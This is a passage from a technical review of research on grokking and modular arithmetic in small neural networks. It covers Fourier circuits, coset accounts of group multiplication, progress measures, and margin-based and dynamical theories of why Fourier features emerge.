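where $\phi$ and $\psi$ are fixed shifts. It contains no products. This can be consistent with the earlier finding of products in the neurons' outputs, because ReLU creates them: applying it to a sum of two waves gives, among other terms, a wave in $a+b$.

In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, a paper for ICLR 2026, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) worked out what this form implies for all the neurons of one frequency as a group. If each neuron's two shifts are equal, $\phi = \psi$, the inputs to the group depend on only two quantities, $\cos w_ka + \cos w_kb$ and $\sin w_ka + \sin w_kb$. Plotted for all pairs, these fill a disc, which is the pizza's geometry. If the shifts are unrelated, the group needs four quantities, and the pairs form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Adding the coordinates of the two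 inputs flattens the torus into the disc. Neither case can produce the clock's geometry, in which every pair already lies on a single circle.

They then measured the shifts in hundreds of trained networks. Networks with fixed attention and networks with learned attention both had nearly equal shifts, and the two distributions were almost indistinguishable. Networks that received the two embeddings side by side, instead of added together, formed the torus. They also downloaded one of the original clock networks and found that two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation in the group of neurons they analysed. The network had the same disc as the pizza. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't occur naturally in practice.

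This is strong evidence that the two kinds of network have the same geometry at the first hidden layer. It doesn't fully explain the differences in their outputs. On a scale from 0 to 1, where a low value means that the right answer's score depends heavily on the distance between the inputs, the original pizza network scored 0.17 and the original clock network 0.85. The attention formula from the network with $p = 113$ suggests how both findings could hold. With $v_a$ and $v_b$ for the vectors that a head averages, its output is

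$$\tfrac12(v_a+v_b) + \alpha(\cos w_ka-\cos w_kb)(v_a-v_b).$$

The first term is the pizza algorithm's midpoint, and the second contains the clock algorithm's products. A network with learned attention can therefore combine a large pizza term with a smaller correction that makes its scores less sensitive to distance. On this reading, the clock and pizza algorithms are two ends of a range of possible algorithms.

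Most of these comparisons concern what networks learn, whether or not they grok. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained networks on 90% of all pairs, and with that much data there is usually little or no grokking delay. Their results support the idea that networks learn a common solution to modular addition, but can't explain why some networks take so long to learn it.

### Beyond addition

The numbers used in modular addition form a group, which is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them, where every step can be undone. The reorderings of a set of objects also form a group, in which doing one reordering after another gives a third. If networks learn a general method for groups, Fourier multiplication should be one case of it.

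Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed such a method. It gives each element $g$ a matrix $\rho(g)$, chosen so that multiplying matrices matches combining elements: $\rho(a)\rho(b) = \rho(ab)$. (Mathematicians call this a representation of the group, in a different sense from a network's representation of its inputs.) The score for $c$ is the trace, or sum of the diagonal entries, of

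$$\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c)^{-1}.$$

The trace is largest when the product is the identity matrix, which happens when $c$ is the right answer. For modular addition, $\rho(a)$ can be a rotation by the angle $w_ka$. Multiplying rotations adds their angles, so the trace is $2\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, the same score as in Fourier multiplication.

Chughtai and colleagues trained networks on seven groups, using two architectures and four random starts for each. In their main example, the group of 120 reorderings of five objects, two sets of matrices accounted for 85% of the variation in the scores. Removing the components that matched the larger set's products $\rho(ab)$ raised the loss from about $2 \times 10^{-6}$ to 7.55. They found the same family of circuits for every group, but which sets of matrices the networks used, and how many, varied between runs. They call this weak universality, as opposed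 to strong universality, in which every network would learn the same circuits.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the set-up for reorderings of five and six objects in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and reached a different conclusion. They found that most neurons' inputs took only a few distinct values, each shared by a set of reorderings. These sets are called cosets, and one example is the set of all reorderings that move object 1 to position 5. They argue that the network finds the answer by identifying which cosets contain it.

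Their circuit can be described without matrices. Two reorderings in a row move object 1 to position 5 exactly when the first moves it to some intermediate position $m$ and the second moves whatever is at $m$ to position 5. A neuron can therefore assign the five possible values of $m$ the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 for one input and their negatives for the other. The two contributions cancel exactly when the intermediate positions match. ReLU also outputs zero for negative sums, so the network needs a second neuron with the signs reversed to tell a match from a mismatch with a negative sum. Checking this for all 25 pairs of object and position identifies any reordering of five objects.

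The two teams could disagree about such a small network partly because their descriptions overlap mathematically. Any function that records whether a given object lands in a given position is a constant plus a combination of entries from one of the sets of matrices that Chughtai and colleagues detected, so a search for those matrices would also detect neurons that only track cosets. Removing the matrix components would damage the network under either account, because they carry the information about the answer. Such tests are therefore better evidence of what the network computes than of how it does so. The neuron-level pattern that Stander and colleagues found is more specific, so their account is better supported for reorderings. They caution that it is very hard to be confident about interpretations even in a setting this simple.

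Cosets don't carry over directly to addition modulo 113. Because 113 is prime, the only cosets are single numbers and the whole set, and neither helps. McCracken and colleagues therefore propose a looser version based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how to identify a number from its remainders. For example, if a number from 0 to 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. In a network, each frequency acts like one remainder. At frequency 14 with $p = 113$, numbers that differ by 8 are neighbours on the circle, so the cosine narrows the answer $c$ down to a group such as $c-16$, $c-8$, $c$, $c+8$ and $c+16$. McCracken and colleagues call this group an approximate coset. Other frequencies have different neighbours, so only the right answer is in every frequency's group.

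This account predicts how many frequencies a network needs. McCracken and colleagues prove that a number proportional to $\log p$ is enough to separate the right answer from the rest. For $p = 113$, their formula implies that four random frequencies have at least an even chance of putting every wrong answer 10% or more below the top score. In trained networks, the number of frequencies also grew roughly as the logarithm of the modulus. One exception is a network with a single hidden layer and no trainable embeddings, which learns every available frequency. Adding either trainable embeddings or another layer reduces the number to a handful, and the team doesn't know why.

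It is less clear that sharing approximate cosets makes all the networks instances of one algorithm. Any neuron that follows a wave is active on a run of neighbouring numbers, so finding that neurons follow waves almost guarantees approximate cosets. The main empirical finding is that waves appear so widely. The extension to every group remains a conjecture, since the team didn't test groups between modular addition, the simplest case, and the reorderings.

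### The same algorithm in more or fewer neurons

Two networks can run the same algorithm and still divide the work differently among their neurons. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, found that the learning rule controls this division. By learning rule they mean the method that works out each neuron's share of the error, together with the optimizer that turns those signals into weight changes. They trained networks on addition modulo 31 and measured the effective number of neurons in the first hidden layer as

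$$\frac{\left(\sum_j a_j\right)^2}{\sum_j a_j^2},$$

where $a_j$ is the size of neuron $j$'s outgoing weights. The result is 256 if all 256 neurons have equal outgoing weights, and 1 if a single neuron has all the weight.

Training with Adam, a standard optimizer, gave about 154 effective neurons. Rescaling the gradients to the same size for every neuron in the layer, without changing their direction, raised that number to 254. Both versions used Fourier multiplication and had a similar training loss, but average test accuracy fell from 99.8% to 97.6% with rescaling.

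The difference comes from the balance between each neuron's gradient and its weight decay. In this set-up, Adam adds the decay to the gradient before rescaling them together, so a neuron with a weak gradient mostly shrinks. To test this explanation, Sager and colleagues adjusted only each neuron's decay, and the computation spread just as widely. When they equalised the gradients but kept each neuron's ratio of gradient to decay unchanged, the circuit stayed concentrated.

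The concentration develops during the grokking delay. The standard networks used nearly all their neurons when they first fitted the training set, and about 60% by the time test accuracy reached 95%. The learning rule also affected whether a network grokked. With some rules, including one that keeps only the sign of each gradient, networks fitted the training data but their test accuracy stayed near zero for all 15,000 epochs.

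The size of a circuit affects how well a network tolerates losing neurons and how quickly it learns a related task. When neurons were removed from weakest to strongest, concentrated networks could lose 62% of them before test accuracy fell to 90%, compared with 20% for spread-out networks. Spread-out networks were more robust when neurons were removed at random. Concentrated networks learned subtraction in 640 epochs on average, compared with 1,540 for spread-out networks and 1,410 for networks trained from scratch. Much of that advantage came from their idle neurons, since learning subtraction took about 1,200 epochs without them.

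## Does the Fourier circuit form before test accuracy rises?

A network that has grokked addition modulo 113 computes its answers by Fourier multiplication, but its final weights don't show when that circuit formed. The circuit might have appeared around epoch 10,000, when test accuracy rose, or it might have been growing for thousands of epochs before that. We can't tell which from test accuracy, because a network with a half-built circuit can still give wrong answers. Nanda and colleagues therefore measured the network's performance throughout training, both with only the key frequencies and with those frequencies removed.

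### Restricted and excluded loss

For each possible answer $c$, the network gives each of the 113 × 113 input pairs a score. A Fourier transform rewrites this table as a sum of waves in $a$ and $b$. Researchers can then delete some of the waves, turn the rest back into scores and compute the loss as usual.

Restricted loss is the network's loss when its output keeps only a constant and the waves that Fourier multiplication needs, which make up $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ and $\sin(w_k(a+b))$ at the five key frequencies. It is low when the Fourier circuit gives the right answers, whatever the rest of the network does.

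Excluded loss is the network's loss after deleting only the key-frequency waves. Nanda and colleagues compute it on the training data, where a memorising network performs well. It is low when the network can answer the training examples without the Fourier circuit, and it rises as the network comes to depend on that circuit.

Excluded loss can separate memorisation from Fourier multiplication because memorisation spreads across frequencies. A network that has only memorised gives the right answer a high score on a scattered 30% of the pairs, and reproducing that scattered pattern takes nearly all the frequencies. Deleting the five key frequencies out of 56 therefore leaves most of the pattern intact. Fourier multiplication relies almost entirely on the key frequencies, so deleting them makes a fully trained network perform worse than guessing.

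### Three phases of one training run

Nanda and colleagues divide the training run into memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup. They also track how unevenly the strength of the embeddings and output weights is spread across the frequencies, labelled "concentration" in the last row of the table.

| | Memorisation (epochs 0–1,400) | Circuit formation (1,400–9,400) | Cleanup (9,400–14,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
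| Training loss | falls | flat | stays low |
| Test loss | high | flat and high | drops suddenly |
| Excluded loss | falls | rises | levels off |
| Restricted loss | high | starts to fall | keeps falling |
| Concentration | nearly flat | rises slowly | rises sharply |

During memorisation, training loss and excluded loss fall together, so the network is fitting the data without the key frequencies.

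Over the next 8,000 epochs, the filtered loss curves change while the ordinary ones barely move. The network fits the training examples as well as before but relies increasingly on the key frequencies, and predictions made from those frequencies alone improve. The sum of the squared weights also falls slowly.

The jump in test accuracy comes only during cleanup, because the Fourier circuit shares the output with whatever remains of the memorised solution. Write the score for answer $c$ as $F(a+b-c) + M(a,b,c)$, where $F$ is the Fourier circuit's contribution and $M$ is everything else. On a training pair, $M$ favours the right answer. On an unseen pair it is close to noise, and it can strongly favour a wrong one. The network answers an unseen pair correctly only if, for every wrong answer $c$,

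$$F(0) - F(a+b-c) \;>\; M(a,b,c) - M(a,b,a+b).$$

Restricted loss leaves out most of $M$, so it can fall long before this condition holds. During cleanup, weight decay shrinks the memorised part, the sum of the squared weights drops sharply, and many unseen pairs start to meet the condition within a short time.

The last two phases, circuit formation and cleanup, overlap. Nanda and colleagues describe the circuit as formed well before grokking, but restricted loss keeps falling throughout cleanup, so the circuit is still improving as the memorised part disappears. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) reports a similar pattern in its own network, with memorisation followed by two stages of generalisation and a turning point near step 10,000.

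The other four runs went through the same phases. All five networks finished memorising by about epoch 1,400, but they formed the circuit and cleaned up at different times, so the differences in the delay arose after memorisation. When Nanda and colleagues switched off weight decay, excluded loss never rose, so the circuit doesn't seem to have formed, and the network never grokked.

### How much depends on hindsight?

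Nanda and colleagues identified the key frequencies from the finished network and then looked for them at earlier epochs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes this as the usual way to build a progress measure. The key frequencies vary from run to run, so someone watching the run at epoch 3,000 would not have known which ones to keep and could not have computed restricted loss.

Nanda and colleagues also computed excluded loss separately for each of the 56 frequencies and took the largest value, which doesn't require knowing which frequencies the trained network uses. They report broadly similar curves. This method still requires knowing in advance that the network will compute with waves. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) reports measures that reveal hidden progress on several tasks without any such knowledge, but they are harder to interpret.

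Restricted loss has another weakness. The Fourier transform covers every input pair, including the training pairs that the network has memorised. Extracting a wave in $a+b$ means averaging over pairs with the same sum, and about 30% of those are training pairs on which the right answer already has a high score. A network that had only memorised would therefore show a faint trace of the correct rule. With five of the 56 frequencies kept, the trace has less than 3% of the strength of the memorised scores, which is too little to lower restricted loss much. But it could still raise accuracy, which requires only that the right answer score highest, by any margin. Nanda and colleagues also found that keeping only the key frequencies improved the network's accuracy during training, but this is weaker evidence of an early circuit than the fall in restricted loss.

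Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, used a test that avoids both problems. They trained networks with one hidden layer on 80% of the addition table modulo 31. At intervals during training, they fitted a fresh output layer to the hidden neurons' activity, using only the training pairs, and tested it on the unseen pairs. This measured how well the hidden features could support correct answers on unseen pairs. The fresh layer never became part of the network, so it did not affect training.

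In all 20 runs, the fresh output layer first reached 90% accuracy on unseen pairs at step 6,500, while the networks themselves reached it between steps 9,631 and 11,665. Between steps 4,500 and 12,000, training loss varied by less than 8%, but the share of variation in the hidden neurons that depends only on $a+b$ rose from about 0.02 to nearly 0.12. This share would be only 0.4 even in a network with squared activations and the best possible separation between right and wrong answers. In these networks, the hidden features supported generalisation about 3,000 steps before the network's own output layer used them effectively.

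The result doesn't clearly extend to transformers. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan trained 30 of them, and in every one the fresh output layer lagged behind the network, by a median of 500 to 1,200 steps depending on the set-up. This may be because a fresh layer can fit the training pairs with memorised features as well as Fourier ones, whereas restricted loss filters out the memorised ones. All these experiments also used an unusual training rule that makes every step the same length, however small the gradient. So they support early formation of useful features in shallow networks, but the evidence for transformers still comes mainly from restricted and excluded loss.

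### Do other tasks show hidden progress?

Networks trained on modular multiplication show Fourier waves if researchers list the numbers in the right order. When $p$ is prime, every number from 1 to $p-1$ is a power of some fixed number modulo $p$, and multiplying two powers adds their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, starting from $3^0$. Since $2 = 3^2$ and $6 = 3^3$, their product is $3^5 = 5$. A network can therefore multiply by adding angles, but its waves look scrambled in the ordinary order 1, 2, 3 and so on, and appear only when researchers order the numbers by exponent.

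Sivasankar (2026), in *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, trained 60 transformers on multiplication modulo 59, 97 and 113, and measured how many hidden neurons shared the same strongest frequency. In 59 of the 60 networks, exponent order was the first in which this measure passed a fixed threshold and stayed above it for 500 steps, ahead of both the ordinary order and random orders. A fixed threshold favors exponent order because untrained networks already score higher in it. But when Sivasankar required the same rise above the untrained level in each order, exponent order still came first in at least 16 of 20 networks for every modulus.

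This structure usually appeared after the network had fitted its training data and before it generalised. This happened in 18 of 20 networks modulo 59 and 17 of 20 modulo 97, but only 12 of 20 modulo 113, where seven networks showed the structure only when they generalised or later. For permutations of five objects, half of the networks showed it before they had fitted the training set. A flat progress measure may therefore mean that the network has no structure yet, or that the researcher is looking for it in the wrong coordinates.

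The clearest counterexample comes from a task that avoids the problems of hindsight and choice of coordinates. Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, trained a network to tell whether two numbers from 0 to 47 have the same parity. In a 48 × 48 table of all pairs, the right answers form a checkerboard. The checkerboard is a single wave, $(-1)^{i+j}$ for the pair $(i,j)$, so there is only one pattern to look for.

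In the four runs examined, that pattern gave almost no early sign of generalisation. Restricted loss stayed near chance level for nearly the whole plateau, which lasted thousands of epochs, and began to fall only about 50 epochs before the ordinary test loss did. Excluded loss kept falling until around the transition, when it began to rise. The share of activity in the last hidden layer that followed the checkerboard stayed near zero until the network was about to generalise.

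The experiment has two limitations. Lin and Wang chose runs with a long plateau and a concentrated rise in accuracy, and only 105 of 1,000 candidates met their criteria. This choice may favour networks whose internal change is also sudden. Lin and Wang also report only the checkerboard, a pattern that combines both numbers. A network could make real progress by first learning whether each number is even or odd, but that progress would not appear in the checkerboard.

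Lin and Wang also found direct evidence that training changed during the plateau. They raised or lowered weight decay for 500 epochs, restored it, and recorded when the network generalised. Early in the plateau, the size of the change in weight decay had no consistent effect on the timing. Starting roughly 4,000 epochs before test accuracy reached 90%, larger increases brought generalisation forward more, and larger decreases delayed it more. Until then, the weight norm had stayed within about 4% of its value when the network first fitted the training data, so a gradual fall in the norm doesn't explain why the effect became consistent.

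Late changes to weight decay also had little effect on which solution the network reached. Lin and Wang interpolated linearly between the weights of the disturbed and undisturbed networks, taken when each reached 95% test accuracy. Test loss hardly rose along this line when the change was late, but often became high when it was early. The effect on timing also became orderly before generalisation in sparse parity and in addition modulo 67. In the checkerboard task, the network therefore entered a different stage of training long before the Fourier measures changed.

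The experiments clearly show hidden progress for modular addition and, in most networks, for modular multiplication. They also show it for sparse parity, using measures specific to that task. Lin and Wang didn't find it in the signals they measured on the checkerboard task, so a network doesn't necessarily build up a Fourier rule gradually and visibly.

### Can a progress measure predict the jump?

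Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they can't predict when test accuracy will jump. Their measures change fairly smoothly, but there is no known threshold at which the network will start to generalise. The condition on $F$ and $M$ suggests that this is because the timing depends on the memorised part as well as the Fourier circuit, so measuring the circuit alone isn't enough to predict it.

Sivasankar's results fit this account. Across the three multiplication tasks and six tasks on other groups, networks whose structure appeared early were only slightly more likely to generalise early, with a rank correlation of 0.18. Appearing before generalisation is also weak evidence that a quantity is related to the circuit, because any quantity that changes while a network fits its training data will come before grokking. Memorisation preceded generalisation in all 179 runs that grokked, and its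 average lead was longer than that of the shared frequencies.

Other signals have had some success in predicting grokking. In *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026), an entropy measure accounts for about half the variation in the time left until grokking, though any quantity that changes steadily during a run would account for some of it. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) reports that the curvature of the loss landscape starts to rise 600 to 1,600 steps before networks generalise.

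An early rise is useful as a forecast only if it doesn't also occur in networks that never generalise. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, required forecasts to raise false alarms on no more than 5% of such runs. No forecasting method met this standard on the arithmetic tasks. Some networks had built the complete structure, but something still blocked them from generalising. These networks scored higher on the progress measures than successful networks did before their test accuracy jumped.

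Forecasting worked better for induction heads, the attention components that let a language model continue a sequence it has seen earlier in the text. Induction heads depend on a simpler component that attends to the previous word. In 30 small transformers, this component appeared a median of 975 steps before the ability to copy sequences, and its timing almost perfectly predicted the order in which the transformers acquired that ability. Howe then designed a training language in which attending to the previous word was useful in its own right. With this language, the component also appeared in all ten transformers that Howe had prevented from learning to copy, so its appearance alone falsely predicted copying. Requiring an early improvement in copying at the same time eliminated these false predictions.

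### Is the measured progress a cause?

Excluded loss gives causal evidence that the network uses the key frequencies at a given epoch, because deleting them at that epoch makes it worse at its training examples. This doesn't show that forming the circuit sooner would make test accuracy rise sooner. Sivasankar originally described shared frequencies as a causal precursor of grokking, but later withdrew the claim because the supporting experiment had changed weight decay, not the frequencies themselves.

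Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Progress Measures*, object to progress measures on theoretical grounds. They argue that such measures describe the networks that weight decay produces without proving that weight decay must produce them. They propose to replace the Fourier measures with the average distance between the embeddings of neighbouring numbers,

$$\frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=0}^{p-1}\lVert E_{i+1}-E_i\rVert, \qquad E_p = E_0,$$

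on the theory that weight decay draws neighbours together and so lets the network extend its answers from training pairs to nearby ones.

The proposed replacement doesn't fit the network with $p = 113$. At its key frequencies, consecutive numbers are between 45° and 166° apart on their circles. If the five circles were equally large, neighbours would be more than 15% farther apart than randomly chosen numbers, yet the network adds perfectly. In the experiments of Gu and colleagues, the distance between neighbours' embeddings does fall with test loss, but it would also fall if weight decay shrank all the embeddings. In their deeper transformers, it kept falling while test accuracy fluctuated.

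Their objection is still sound. Restricted and excluded loss show that a Fourier circuit grows during the plateau in modular addition, but they don't explain why training favours sines and cosines over the many other ways to fit the same data.

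## Why does training produce Fourier features at all?

A network can add with sines and cosines, but gradient descent doesn't have to find this method, because other solutions exist even in very small networks. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, construct one that fits every addition pair without concentrating its weights on particular frequencies. To explain why training favours Fourier features, some researchers study the solution it reaches, and others study how the weights change along the way.

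### A solution in closed form

Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, wrote down a full set of weights that solves modular addition. The network has one hidden layer and no trainable embeddings, and its neurons square their inputs instead of applying ReLU. A neuron with frequency $k$ receives $\cos A + \cos B$, where $A = w_ka + \phi$ and $B = w_kb + \psi$. McCracken and colleagues later found the same sum of two waves in trained networks. Squaring it gives

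$$(\cos A+\cos B)^2 = 1 + \tfrac12\cos 2A + \tfrac12\cos 2B + \cos(A-B) + \cos(A+B).$$

Only the last term depends on $a+b$. The neuron's output weight for answer $c$ is $\cos(w_kc+\phi+\psi)$, and multiplying the last term by this weight gives

$$\tfrac12\cos(w_k(a+b-c)) + \tfrac12\cos(w_k(a+b+c)+2\phi+2\psi).$$

The first part is the score that Fourier multiplication needs, and it is the only part of the neuron's output that doesn't depend on the shifts $\phi$ and $\psi$. When many neurons share a frequency but have different shifts, this part adds up while the others tend to cancel. With $N$ neurons and random shifts, the first part grows like $N$ and the rest only like $\sqrt N$. Well-chosen shifts cancel the rest exactly, and nine neurons are enough to do this for one frequency if $\phi$ and $\psi$ take every combination of 0°, 120° and 240°.

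The cancellation relies on the output shift equaling $\phi+\psi$. If the output shift were also random, the wanted part would cancel along with the others.

Gromov also trained networks of this kind on addition modulo 97, using plain gradient descent and no weight decay, and they grokked. Their weights came close to the formula, with output shifts clustered around the sum of the two input shifts. The trained networks needed fewer neurons for perfect accuracy than the formula with random shifts, because training could adjust the shifts to cancel better. Gromov suggests that the network starts to learn these features once it has no other way to lower the training loss. This is a plausible guess, but the formula doesn't prove it.

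The same formula works for any task of the form $f_1(a)+f_2(b)$, such as $a^2+b^2$, once $f_1(a)$ and $f_2(b)$ replace $a$ and $b$. Gromov found no formula for $a^3+ab^2+b$, on which the networks of Power and colleagues also failed to generalize. Gromov's network trained on 90% of the table for this polynomial and never exceeded 1% accuracy on the rest.

Most networks use ReLU, but squaring is a reasonable substitute in the theory. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* reports a test that replaced the activation in a network already trained with ReLU on addition modulo 23. Accuracy stayed perfect with $|x|$ or $x^2$ and fell to about chance with $x$ or $x^3$. This is because $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \tfrac12x + \tfrac12|x|$, and the $\tfrac12x$ parts cancel across neurons with different shifts.

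According to *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026), the input weights of ReLU networks look more like square waves than cosines. Constructed networks were also more accurate with square-wave input weights than with cosines when the activation was ReLU, but less accurate when it was squaring. A square wave is a cosine plus weaker waves at odd multiples of its frequency, so each of these neurons still has one main frequency.

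### The solution with the largest margin

The margin on one example is the right answer's score minus the highest score among the wrong answers, and a network's margin is the smallest of these over the dataset. Scaling up all the weights raises a positive margin without improving the rule the network has learned, so a fair comparison of margins requires networks with the same weight norm.

Morwani and colleagues prove that Fourier features give the largest margin in a network like Gromov's with at least $4(p-1)$ hidden neurons (eight per frequency). In every such network that reaches this margin, each neuron uses a single frequency, and every frequency appears in at least one neuron. The full theorem, which *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) restates, also requires the output shift to equal the sum of the input shifts, as in Gromov's formula.

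The effect of a single neuron on the average margin shows why. Suppose its weights mix several frequencies. At frequency $k$, let $\alpha_k$ and $\beta_k$ be the amplitudes of the input waves for $a$ and $b$, and $\gamma_k$ the amplitude of the output wave, with shifts $\phi_k$, $\psi_k$ and $\chi_k$. Averaged over all pairs and all wrong answers, the neuron raises the right answer's lead by an amount proportional to

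$$\sum_k \alpha_k\beta_k\gamma_k\cos(\phi_k+\psi_k-\chi_k).$$

The cosine is largest when $\chi_k = \phi_k+\psi_k$. Mixing frequencies reduces a neuron's total contribution because each frequency contributes in proportion to the product of three amplitudes. If a neuron divides its squared weights equally between two frequencies, each amplitude falls by a factor of $\sqrt2$ and each product by a factor of about 2.8. The two frequencies together then contribute only 71% of what a single frequency would.

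The average margin explains why each neuron has one frequency, but the theorem is about the smallest margin. Combining all the frequencies equally puts every wrong answer the same distance below the right one, as in the example with $p=7$, so no wrong answer has a smaller margin than the others.

According to a known theorem about weight decay, as the penalty on the weights approaches zero, the margin of the network that minimises the penalised loss approaches the largest possible value. This is a reason to expect training with weight decay to favour waves over other solutions that fit the data.

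The theorem uses an unusual norm that adds the cubes of the neurons' individual norms. In this network, doubling a neuron's size multiplies both its contribution to the scores and its penalty under the cubic norm by eight, so the norm favours neither a few large neurons nor many small ones. Ordinary weight decay adds squares, so the penalty would rise only fourfold, which favours a few large neurons. When Morwani and colleagues trained networks with the cubic penalty, the margin approached its predicted maximum. Their ReLU network, trained modulo 71 with the ordinary penalty, also learned neurons with single frequencies, so this part of the result seems fairly robust.

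The number of frequencies is less robust. The theorem predicts that a network will use all of them, which agrees with the one-layer networks without trainable embeddings that puzzled McCracken and colleagues. It doesn't explain why the transformer with $p=113$ used only five.

The theorem also assumes that the training set contains every pair, so there are no unseen pairs to generalise to. For partial training data, Mohamadi, Li and colleagues prove in *Grokking modular arithmetic can be explained by margin maximization* that solutions that maximise the margin relative to their largest single weight generalise from a number of examples that grows roughly as $p^{5/3}$, more slowly than the $p^2$ pairs in the table. They also found that gradient descent tended to maximise the margin in practice, even without a penalty on the weights.

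Both results concern the end of training. They don't show which path gradient descent takes or how long it stays near a memorised solution, so they are much more useful for explaining why the network generalises than why it does so late.

### How one frequency takes over a neuron

The same sum of products describes the beginning of training. When the weights are small, the network gives all answers nearly equal scores, so lowering the cross-entropy loss is almost the same as raising the average margin. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* uses this approximation to track each frequency in each neuron, assuming squared activations, small starting weights and a training set that contains every pair.

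In this network the two inputs share their weights, so $\alpha_k=\beta_k$ and $\phi_k=\psi_k$. The remaining misalignment is $\delta_k = 2\phi_k-\chi_k$, and the amplitudes follow

$$\frac{d\alpha_k}{dt} \approx 2p\,\alpha_k\gamma_k\cos\delta_k, \qquad \frac{d\gamma_k}{dt} \approx p\,\alpha_k^2\cos\delta_k .$$

No other frequency or neuron appears in these equations, so each frequency grows independently. It grows faster when its amplitude is larger and its shifts are better aligned. The misalignment shrinks over time, and it shrinks faster when the amplitudes are large.

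Small differences at the start therefore become very large. In a simplified case, a single amplitude $x$ grows according to $dx/dt = x^2$. If it starts at 1.1, it reaches 110 at time 0.9, but if it starts at 1, it reaches only 10, so a 10% lead has grown to a factor of 11.

The paper proves that when frequencies start with equal amplitudes, the one with the smallest misalignment very probably takes over the neuron. In simulations with unequal amplitudes, a larger starting amplitude also helps a frequency take over. Random starting weights can therefore determine the frequencies, which explains why Nanda and colleagues found different key frequencies in different runs.

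Sharing the input weights makes $\phi=\psi$, so two of the unwanted terms in Gromov's formula no longer cancel, and they create false peaks at the answers $2a$ and $2b$. By the paper's calculation, these peaks are half as high as the true one. The network can still answer correctly, and larger weights make it more confident.

The proof doesn't cover grokking, because it assumes the network trains on every pair, but the paper also reports an experiment that trained on 75% of the pairs modulo 23. By the end of memorisation, at about step 2,200, a leading frequency was already visible in the neurons, mixed with noise at other frequencies. Over the next several thousand steps, the leading frequencies grew while weight decay removed the others, and test loss fell sharply. The weight norm was still rising at this point and began to fall only when test accuracy was close to perfect. Gromov likewise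 saw the weight norms start to grow at the onset of grokking, so a falling norm can't be what starts generalisation in every network.

The two studies differ on how early the waves appear. Gromov saw no periodic structure when the network first fitted its training data, but Gromov's measure of how concentrated the weights are on a few frequencies rose slowly from the start of training and faster around the time of grokking. This looks like a difference of degree, and Gromov's networks also trained on a smaller share of the pairs.

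### What starts the hidden layer learning?

Growth from small weights doesn't explain why a network memorises first. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (Tian, 2025) gives a theory that includes this early memorisation. The network again has one hidden layer, but is trained on squared error. At first, only the output layer learns much, and it fits the training data using the hidden layer's nearly random features. Each hidden neuron then learns a feature independently, and in the last stage the neurons begin to affect one another.

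The second stage depends on the gradient that reaches the hidden layer. After the output layer has settled, this gradient is roughly proportional to the strength of weight decay. Without weight decay it vanishes, because a perfect fit leaves no error to correct. Tian tested this on addition modulo 71, training on 40% of the pairs from 15 random starts. Only the networks with a small weight decay grokked.

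Under this theory, weaker weight decay should therefore lengthen the delay by making the features form more slowly, roughly in inverse proportion. Gromov's networks grokked with no weight decay, which Tian attributes to a large learning rate. A large rate could have given the hidden layer enough of a useful gradient before the output layer finished fitting.

During the second stage, each neuron climbs an energy function,

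$$\mathcal E = \frac12\sum_c\Big(\sum_{(a,b):\,a+b\equiv c}(h(a,b)-\bar h)\Big)^2,$$

where $h(a,b)$ is the neuron's output, $\bar h$ is its average, and the inner sum runs over the training pairs with answer $c$. The energy is high when the neuron responds differently to different answers. With squared activations, weights of fixed length and every pair in the training set, Tian proves that for odd $p$ every local peak is a wave of a single frequency. All these peaks are equally high. The data favour waves, then, but no particular wave, which again leaves the choice to the starting weights.

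In the last stage, neurons with similar outputs push each other apart. Once the network has learned some frequencies, the energy has peaks only at those it hasn't learned, so the neurons together learn a varied set. Like the margin theorem, this account fits shallow networks that use every frequency better than transformers that learn only a few.

Tian also calculates that a random training set of the order of $p\log p$ pairs is enough to preserve the peaks, so the required share of the table falls as $\log p/p$. Going from $p=50$ to $p=100$ should cut that share by about 40%. In experiments with many moduli and some related groups, the share at which networks began to generalise followed the predicted curve closely.

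With too little data, training can end at peaks that correspond to memorised examples instead of at Fourier features. On addition modulo 127 with 20% of the pairs, networks with small learning rates found Fourier features, while a larger learning rate led to a solution that had higher energy but didn't generalise. When data are scarce, training may therefore produce Fourier features only because it reaches them first and stays there.

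An intervention in Tian's experiments supports the proposed role of the gradient. Starting the output layer at zero should remove the random noise from the first gradients that reach the hidden layer, and it sped up feature learning, by as much as ten times in some deeper networks. But the theory doesn't calculate how long the network takes to pass from one stage to the next, so it can't yet predict the full delay.

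### Where the waves come from

Most of these calculations start by rewriting the weights as waves, which assumes that waves are the right patterns to look for. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) instead derives the waves from statistics of the training data.

If $p=7$ and the first input $a$ is 3, the answer for each second input $b$ is $b+3$, so the table linking $b$ to the answer is a shift by three places. Each value of $a$ gives a different shift. Shifting a wave moves its starting point but keeps its frequency, while most other patterns change into something else. The waves are the shared eigenvectors of all the shifts. Wang and colleagues write the main part of the gradient in terms of these eigenvectors, which separates it into one set of equations for each frequency. This step requires no prior knowledge of the Fourier circuit.

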